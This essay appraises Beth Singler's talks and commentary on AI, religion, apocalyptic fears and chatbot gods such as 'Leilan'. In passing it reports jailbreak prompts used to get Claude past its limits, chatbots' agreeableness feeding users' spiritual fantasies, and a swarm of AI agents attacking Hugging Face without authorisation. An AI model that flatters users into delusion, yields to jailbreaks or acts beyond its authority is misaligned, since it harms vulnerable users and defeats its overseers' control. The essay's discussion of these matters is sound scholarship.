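Singler was on a panel at Greenbelt, a Christian arts festival in England, in 2023 and gave a talk there in 2024. In May 2025 she joined a panel on "Human, God and AI" at the Kirchentag, a large gathering of German Protestants, in Hannover. In January 2026 she gave a keynote on AI ethics and faith at Lambeth Palace, the London residence of the Archbishop of Canterbury. In May 2026 she gave another keynote, "The Stories We Tell About AI", at the Royal Society of Medicine. Her CV lists only the titles of these talks. The last title is very close to that of a talk she gave at a British Foreign Office workshop in Berlin in March 2017, but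 the talks themselves may have been quite different.

The CV also shows that her audiences were mixed from early on. She was meeting faith leaders at Windsor from 2017, and she spoke at Amazon and Google DeepMind in 2018. She also continued to take part in science festivals. Her talk "Are the AI Gods Coming?" was on the programme of Scientifica in Zurich in August 2026. The listing in the Digital Society Initiative's *Scientifica 2026* (2026) has no abstract, so it doesn't show how she answered the question. Baumann (2026), in *A Look Back at Scientifica 2026*, puts attendance at around 40,000 for the whole festival, which held events across the city over nine days.

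Two texts from 2025 are more helpful for judging whether her message changes with the audience. One is her opening speech at an academic conference in Zurich. The other has the same title as a talk she gave in London to the Sea of Faith Network, a group that explores religion as a human creation. Singler says she does not script her talks, so the second text may differ from what she said there.

At the conference, in *Introductory Speech* (2025), she argued that the great change since 2016 was that people could talk to AI. In 2016, AI seemed to exist only in laboratories and to win an occasional game. She suggested that conversation reassured people because they assume they can persuade anything they can talk to, and so talk of AI moved from fear towards hope. She admitted that she could not quantify this shift. Her firmest evidence is about governments. For example, President Macron used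 the word "accelerate" 19 times in a speech at the Paris AI summit. This evidence doesn't show that ordinary users had become more hopeful.

*Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, Singler's text for the Sea of Faith, covers much of the same ground, including governments that want to speed AI up and people who believe they have met a god in a chatbot, but it is more personal. She prefers to avoid large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, because their makers used authors' work without asking. She also objects to the environmental harm and the use of cheap labour in poorer countries. She doesn't expect believers to share one view. She is often asked which religion is most likely to reject AI, and says the question is impossible to answer.

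Singler explains the chatbot gods partly by chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, and partly by the Barnum effect, in which people take a general statement, such as a horoscope, as a description of themselves. The first explanation is stronger. A chatbot's reply may feel personal because it draws on what the user has just typed, whereas a horoscope is the same for everyone born in the same month.

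Her most interesting example is a small community that formed around Leilan, a goddess whom users found by typing odd fragments of text into an LLM. The community has AI-generated professors who write about her. Singler removed the identifying details from essays by one of these professors and sent the essays to theologians she knew at Cambridge. They responded extremely negatively, and one wondered whether the writer had used AI. The test was informal and included no human essays for comparison. The theologians' reaction is somewhat reassuring, but Singler worries about readers without their training, who may come across such a professor with no explanation of what it is.

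She then compares AI-generated text to bindweed that strangles human research, and says that on this point she may be closer to the "Doomers", people who fear an AI apocalypse. The agreement is loose, since they mostly fear that AI will kill everyone or take control, while she is describing a slow decline in what people know.

The two texts suggest that she adjusts her tone and examples to her audience more than her argument. The larger change came between 2016 and 2025. In 2016 she wasn't much worried about anthropomorphism, and her examples were a vacuum cleaner and some robots that people had pushed over. By 2025, when machines could reply to people, she was warning that anthropomorphism could hide the abuses of power behind AI. The Sea of Faith text does not mention her earlier concern that people might wrong an intelligent machine by treating it as an object, although machines had by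 then come much closer to the kind she had in mind.

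## Broadcast and press commentary on AI as apocalypse and as god

Much of Singler's radio and press work concerns the ideas that AI will end the world and that it is or will become a god. She discussed the apocalypse at greatest length in 2023 and 2024, after the success of ChatGPT started a public argument about human extinction. Since 2025 she has spoken more about people who find gods in chatbots.

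### The Terminator at forty

Her main broadcast on the apocalypse is *I'll Be Back: 40 Years of The Terminator*, a documentary she presented for BBC Radio 4 in March 2024. Singler (2025) later put the recording on her website as *I'll be back*. In the 1984 film, machines have hunted humanity almost to extinction by 2029. They send a cyborg, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to the man who will lead the human resistance.

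Singler discusses the making of the film with its producer, Gale Anne Hurd. The other contributors are Paul Franklin, who works in visual effects; Sean French, who wrote a book on the film for the British Film Institute; Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and argues that superintelligent machines would probably kill everyone.

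The programme's description, which Singler posted before the broadcast, credits the film with giving people "a vocabulary and a vision" for the dangers of AI. "Skynet", the name of the film's murderous computer system, has become shorthand for AI that turns on its makers. The description presents the vision in religious terms, calling Connor the mother of "humanity's saviour-to-come" and listing fate and redemption among the film's themes. It also mentions the "delayed apocalypses" of the sequels, in which time travel keeps postponing the end of the world, much as some religious groups have set a new date when a prophecy failed.

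It is less clear that the film shaped the fears of people who study the danger. In Singler and Eiviler's *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion* (2025), Singler recalls Yudkowsky telling her that he had no interest in "soft" science fiction such as the Terminator films. The chapter still likens him to one of the film's resistance fighters, because he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But he was proposing a way to enforce an international ban, and the threat of force is an old, if extreme, idea in arms control. His lack of interest in the films doesn't rule out their influence, since people can absorb a famous film without liking it. Still, the film has probably had more influence on how newspapers illustrate the warnings than on the people who issue them.

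Singler complained about those illustrations in an essay for Campbell and Cheong's collection *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture* (2023). She writes that the press has for decades shown readers scary robots like Schwarzenegger's, along with headlines about a "robopocalypse". One of her examples is the *Daily Mail*'s "AI could wipe out Humanity!" of 31 May 2023. The headline fairly summarised what prominent AI figures had warned of the day before. Pictures of armed robots are more misleading. Bowring (2026), in *RMC Briefing*, summarised the warnings in the news by September 2026 as being about viruses and collapsing infrastructure, neither of which requires armed robots.

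In an interview for the church magazine Reform, *In Bot we trust* (2024), Singler said that the term "AI" covers both working technology and stories about what it might become, and that it is "influenced by science fiction, and by loud voices". As a result, people find it very hard to understand what AI is and how it works. This is easier to defend than a claim that films make people too afraid, because a film can either frighten people with a danger that does not exist or make a serious warning sound like fiction.

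### Extinction warnings as an apocalyptic story

The 2023 essay is also Singler's most direct discussion of AI risk. She wrote it in response to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Singler found the statement "so full of apocalyptic portents".

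In the essay, she describes a growing schism between people who worry about superintelligence and researchers who study present harms, such as biased automated decisions, misinformation and job losses. It reminds her of the division in some faiths between believers who do good works now and those who wait for the rapture. She calls existential risk a recent version of older apocalyptic accounts, "and therefore subject to some of the same flaws". The flaw she means is taking nature for granted when one expects the present world to end. Her example is the Millerites, American Christians who expected Jesus to return in the 1840s and turned away from their farms and harvests.

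The example of the Millerites is weaker than it looks. Leaving their crops in the field was a mistake because Jesus did not come, so the example counts against the fear of AI only if one already thinks that fear is mistaken, or at least unlikely to come true. The Millerites also welcomed the event they expected and could do nothing to stop it, whereas people who warn of extinction from AI want to prevent it.

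The comparison fits the optimists better. Singler and Eiviler extend it to AI hype and to movements that wait for utopias "just around the corner". Singler's text for the Sea of Faith Network describes policymakers who expect AI to fix climate change. Someone who accepts higher emissions today because they expect a future machine to repair the climate is rather like a farmer who neglects the harvest.

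Singler also asks who benefits from the story. In her account, it presents AI as a "god-to-come" that only certain people can placate and control, and those people want to guide regulation themselves, which would leave the economic system as it is. Altman and Hassabis run companies that would have to follow any rules, so their motives are reasonable to examine, but motives don't show that the warning is wrong, and they varied among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google that same month so that he could speak freely about the danger.

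The essay mistakenly describes existential risk as a danger from "fully sentient" AI. The usual argument assumes only a very capable system whose goals conflict with ours, whether or not it is sentient. A reader who is sure that machines can't be conscious might therefore wrongly conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

Singler and Eiviler also call the 2023 statement a "pause letter" and present Yudkowsky's article as a reply to calls that included it. The statement contains no call for a pause, and it came out two months after the article. Yudkowsky was replying to a different letter, in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. He had declined to sign that letter because he thought its signatories were asking for too little. The company heads who signed the later statement went on building more powerful systems. Treating all these texts as examples of one apocalyptic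 genre can obscure what their writers disagree about.

### How a chatbot becomes a god

In *Thanks to AI, God fits right in your pocket*, Singler argues that chatbots can trigger religious experiences and help new religious movements emerge, whether or not anyone intends it. The column, written for Zurich's Digital Society Initiative, appears in the magazine *Inside IT*.

In a fuller explanation in the Sea of Faith text, she cites the agreeableness of chatbots, the Barnum effect, and people's habit of taking fluent language as a sign of intelligence and treating things that talk as persons. A user who raises the end of the world or the nature of the soul is likely to get an interested reply, and may come to believe that the conversation has uncovered a being that was already there. Singler says people send her examples of such "spiritual artificial consciousnesses" every week.

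Some users encourage this with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot past its developer's limits. For their 2024 paper, Singler and Murray Shanahan used two jailbreaks found online to draw Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, into conversations of this kind. One came from LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky founded. Singler and Eiviler note that such prompts might alarm people who worry about existential risk, but the community that shares them believes it is steering AI towards benevolence. Its members talk of "hyperstition", the philosopher Nick Land's word for an idea that helps to make itself true. They try to bring about a benevolent AI by treating it as if it already existed. This has a possible practical basis, because companies train new models on text from the web, which may come to include what people write about a benevolent AI.

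The goddess Leilan had a more technical origin. In 2023 Matthew Watkins, an independent researcher, and Jessica Rumbelow, who runs the AI company Leap Labs, found that some unusual fragments of text made a language model give uncanny answers. The usual explanation is that the fragments were in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever in its training text, so it had learned little about how to use them. When people generated images from two of these fragments, "leilan" seemed to produce a goddess of light and "petertodd" a dark troll god. Watkins knew that "petertodd" might come from a cryptocurrency expert mentioned in the training material. According to Singler, he still thought that something transcendent was happening, and he coined the term "LLM theism" for it.

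### Old gods in new machines

Singler doesn't think these gods are very new. She told Louis Brickell, an 18-year-old classics student who interviewed her in August 2026 for *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that they "fall into existing templates and types of theism" even when their followers claim a new revelation. This is partly because religious ideas always build on earlier ones, and partly because a chatbot reassembles parts of the texts it learned from. The result can look original to someone who knows little about religion or mythology. Some believers say the collective unconscious, or the consciousness of the universe, is expressing itself through the machine, but that idea isn't new either. She also sees a parallel with the "techno-pagans" of the early internet.

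In a magazine interview, Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, Singler says the template in Europe and North America is mainly a simplified Protestant God who knows everything, can do everything and may or may not be good. A machine that keeps getting smarter and is connected to more and more surveillance fits that description easily. She cites Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who founded a church called Way of the Future and argued in 2017 that an AI that does everything a god can do is effectively a god. Singler compares this argument to the Turing test, which measures a machine's intelligence by its behaviour, and adds that a religious believer would find the argument ridiculous because nobody can create a God. She had discussed similar ideas in February 2025 on a podcast, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *AI & Religion*, along with AI-assisted sermons and robot priests in Buddhist temples.

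The same way of thinking appears in Elon Musk's 2014 remark that people risked summoning a demon with AI, and the investor Peter Thiel has talked about the Antichrist in connection with AI's progress. Singler places such remarks on a spectrum "between metaphorical and metaphysical" and says nobody can prove where on it they lie. This works better than counting them all as religion, and it would have helped with the jokes in her 2020 study of Twitter.

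Her point about chatbots recycling their sources is persuasive, but it weakens the other reason, because a system trained on human writing about gods would produce familiar gods even if people could invent something different. The templates are also so broad that it is hard to imagine a god that fits none of them. They seem to include a single all-knowing God, a goddess with a dark counterpart and a conscious universe. In 2020 Singler suspected that the variety of platforms might lead people towards many gods, which is hard to reconcile with a single Protestant God. Perhaps both are right, since predictions of superintelligence tend to be about one supreme machine, while people deal with many in daily life.

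Singler and Eiviler argue that religious language about AI is more than a figure of speech. Shoppers thank the "thrift gods" for a bargain, but the thrift gods don't shape anyone's life, whereas algorithms already affect people's finances and health and what happens on battlefields. The chapter adds that people and companies set the calculations behind algorithms' decisions, which users may not realise when they credit or blame the machine.

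Singler is cautious about the dangers of chatbot religion. In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* reported on people who were losing loved ones to spiritual fantasies fuelled by AI. She asks whether the concern would have become so public if the fantasies had not been spiritual, and whether it is left over from older worries about "cults". These are fair questions from a scholar of new religious movements, but they don't make the harm any smaller. A chatbot that agrees with everything can encourage a conspiracy theory or a ruinous business plan just as easily.

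She also compares chatbots with the telegraph, which inspired Victorian spiritualists to imagine communication with the dead, and leaves open whether AI differs in kind or only in degree. Unlike a telegraph, which only carried messages between people, a chatbot composes the reply. A lonely user can have an apparent revelation at any hour without a medium, a congregation or anyone else there to express doubt.

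### Which religion will accept AI

When Brickell asked Singler for the wrong question, she named the question of which religion is most likely to accept or reject AI. She called it "very wrong-headed" because it treats religions as monoliths. In the Sea of Faith text she adds that rejection ranges from talk of demonic influence to ordinary practical worries, and that every believer can draw the line in a different place.

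Islam is her best example of a religion whose responses to AI are poorly described as "accept" or "reject". In the Farsight interview, she describes technologists who want to digitise more Arabic texts so that language models don't leave out Islamic perspectives. Other Muslims debate whether religious law forbids AI, because it may count as an imitation of human beings. Singler wonders whether language models, which break text into fragments and generate something new from them, suit a tradition in which the fixed wording of texts matters so much. She suggests that older systems with more predictable outputs might suit it better.

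However, differences within a religion don't rule out differences between religions. A survey could ask Catholics, Muslims and Hindus the same questions about AI and find different averages, as surveys on other subjects do. Singler also generalises about traditions when it suits her argument. She told Farsight that AI is harder to fit to a Hindu goddess such as Durga, who has specific characteristics, than to a God defined as all-knowing and all-powerful. Her objection is a good argument against ranking religions but a weaker one against comparing them at all.

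Public audiences ask Singler similar questions. At Greenbelt in 2024, someone asked whether AI would lead to "fake religions". Singler replied by asking what the person meant by "fake". Singler and Eiviler explain that the answer depends on whether one thinks people or gods make religions.

The press has also become interested in how AI and religion influence each other, which is close to what Singler means by entanglement. In August 2026 The Economist interviewed her for an article, and she used its title for her own post, *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI* (2026). The next month the Church Times spoke to her for a feature on whether AI is a threat or an opportunity for young people, which she shared as *Education* (2026).

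### Whether a resemblance to religion counts against a fear

By then the news was again covering AI as a possible apocalypse. According to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, a leading researcher at Anthropic said in early September 2026 that there was a more than ten per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. In July, a swarm of AI agents had launched an unauthorised attack on the AI development platform Hugging Face. The Religion Media Centre, a British organisation that informs journalists about religion, held a briefing on 24 September about religion's role in addressing the threat. Singler lists the briefing among her recent work in *ISSR Conversation, New Video, "The Challenges of AI", November 2026*.

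The centre's next news bulletin, Peacock's *Religion news 25 September 2026*, carried a headline that resistance to the acceleration of AI was "linked to religious ideas of the apocalypse". The headline isn't attributed to anyone, so it may not reflect Singler's opinion, but people may draw this kind of conclusion from her work.

Someone who takes the risk seriously can accept every parallel Singler draws and still reply that none of them shows whether AI could kill us. That depends on how capable the systems become, whether their developers can control them and what people use them for. Almost any true warning of a global catastrophe would sound apocalyptic, because it would involve an end, a few people who saw it coming and a demand that everyone else change course. Robert Oppenheimer said that the first nuclear test had reminded him of a line from the *Bhagavad Gita*, but that religious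 association did not make the bomb less real. Singler herself points out that politicians talk of AI as salvation. If a resemblance to religion discredited a forecast, it would discredit their hopes as much as the fears, and would not help anyone decide whether to speed up or slow down.

The best defence of the comparison is that many groups have predicted the end of the world and all of them have been wrong, so a new prediction deserves suspicion. This argument has some force, especially against precise figures such as ten per cent, which nobody knows how to check. But it matters how people arrive at a prediction. William Miller, who founded the Millerites, calculated his date from the Book of Daniel, while AI researchers can point to the behaviour of systems that other people can test. Miller had nothing comparable to the attack on Hugging Face, which is evidence about how well people control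 their AI systems, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

Singler doesn't claim that the fear is false. "My position is always methodologically agnostic", she told Farsight, meaning that as a researcher she takes no position on whether a belief is true. She was talking about AI gods, but she and Eiviler recommend the same approach to existential risk. In her 2023 essay, she asks whether we should be afraid and never answers no. Near the end she writes only that the story "has many ways of ending". According to UZH News, her university's news site, she prefers not to speculate about the future because the technology is advancing too fast.

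She doesn't always keep to this. The essay contrasts the doomsday prophets with "the very real risks" of biased systems and misinformation, which implies that the risk of extinction is less real. Singler and Eiviler also call the 2023 statement an example of "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that repeats and magnifies an industry's own claims. Calling a warning hype means saying that it exaggerates, and judging that requires some view of how dangerous AI is. They write that a suspicious, agnostic approach can "defuse" inflammatory accounts that obscure immediate ethical concerns. Their example is the AI race between countries, but treating extinction warnings the same way would help only if those warnings were exaggerated.

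The objection therefore applies to her advice about how much attention the danger deserves, but not to her account of where the language and imagery come from. To support that advice, she would need evidence about the machines, which she can't get by studying how people talk. She could drop the suggestion of hype without losing much of her argument. Someone agnostic about the danger can still ask who is telling the story and who profits from it, and insist that governments deal with the harms AI is already doing. Someone who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence could agree with all of that.
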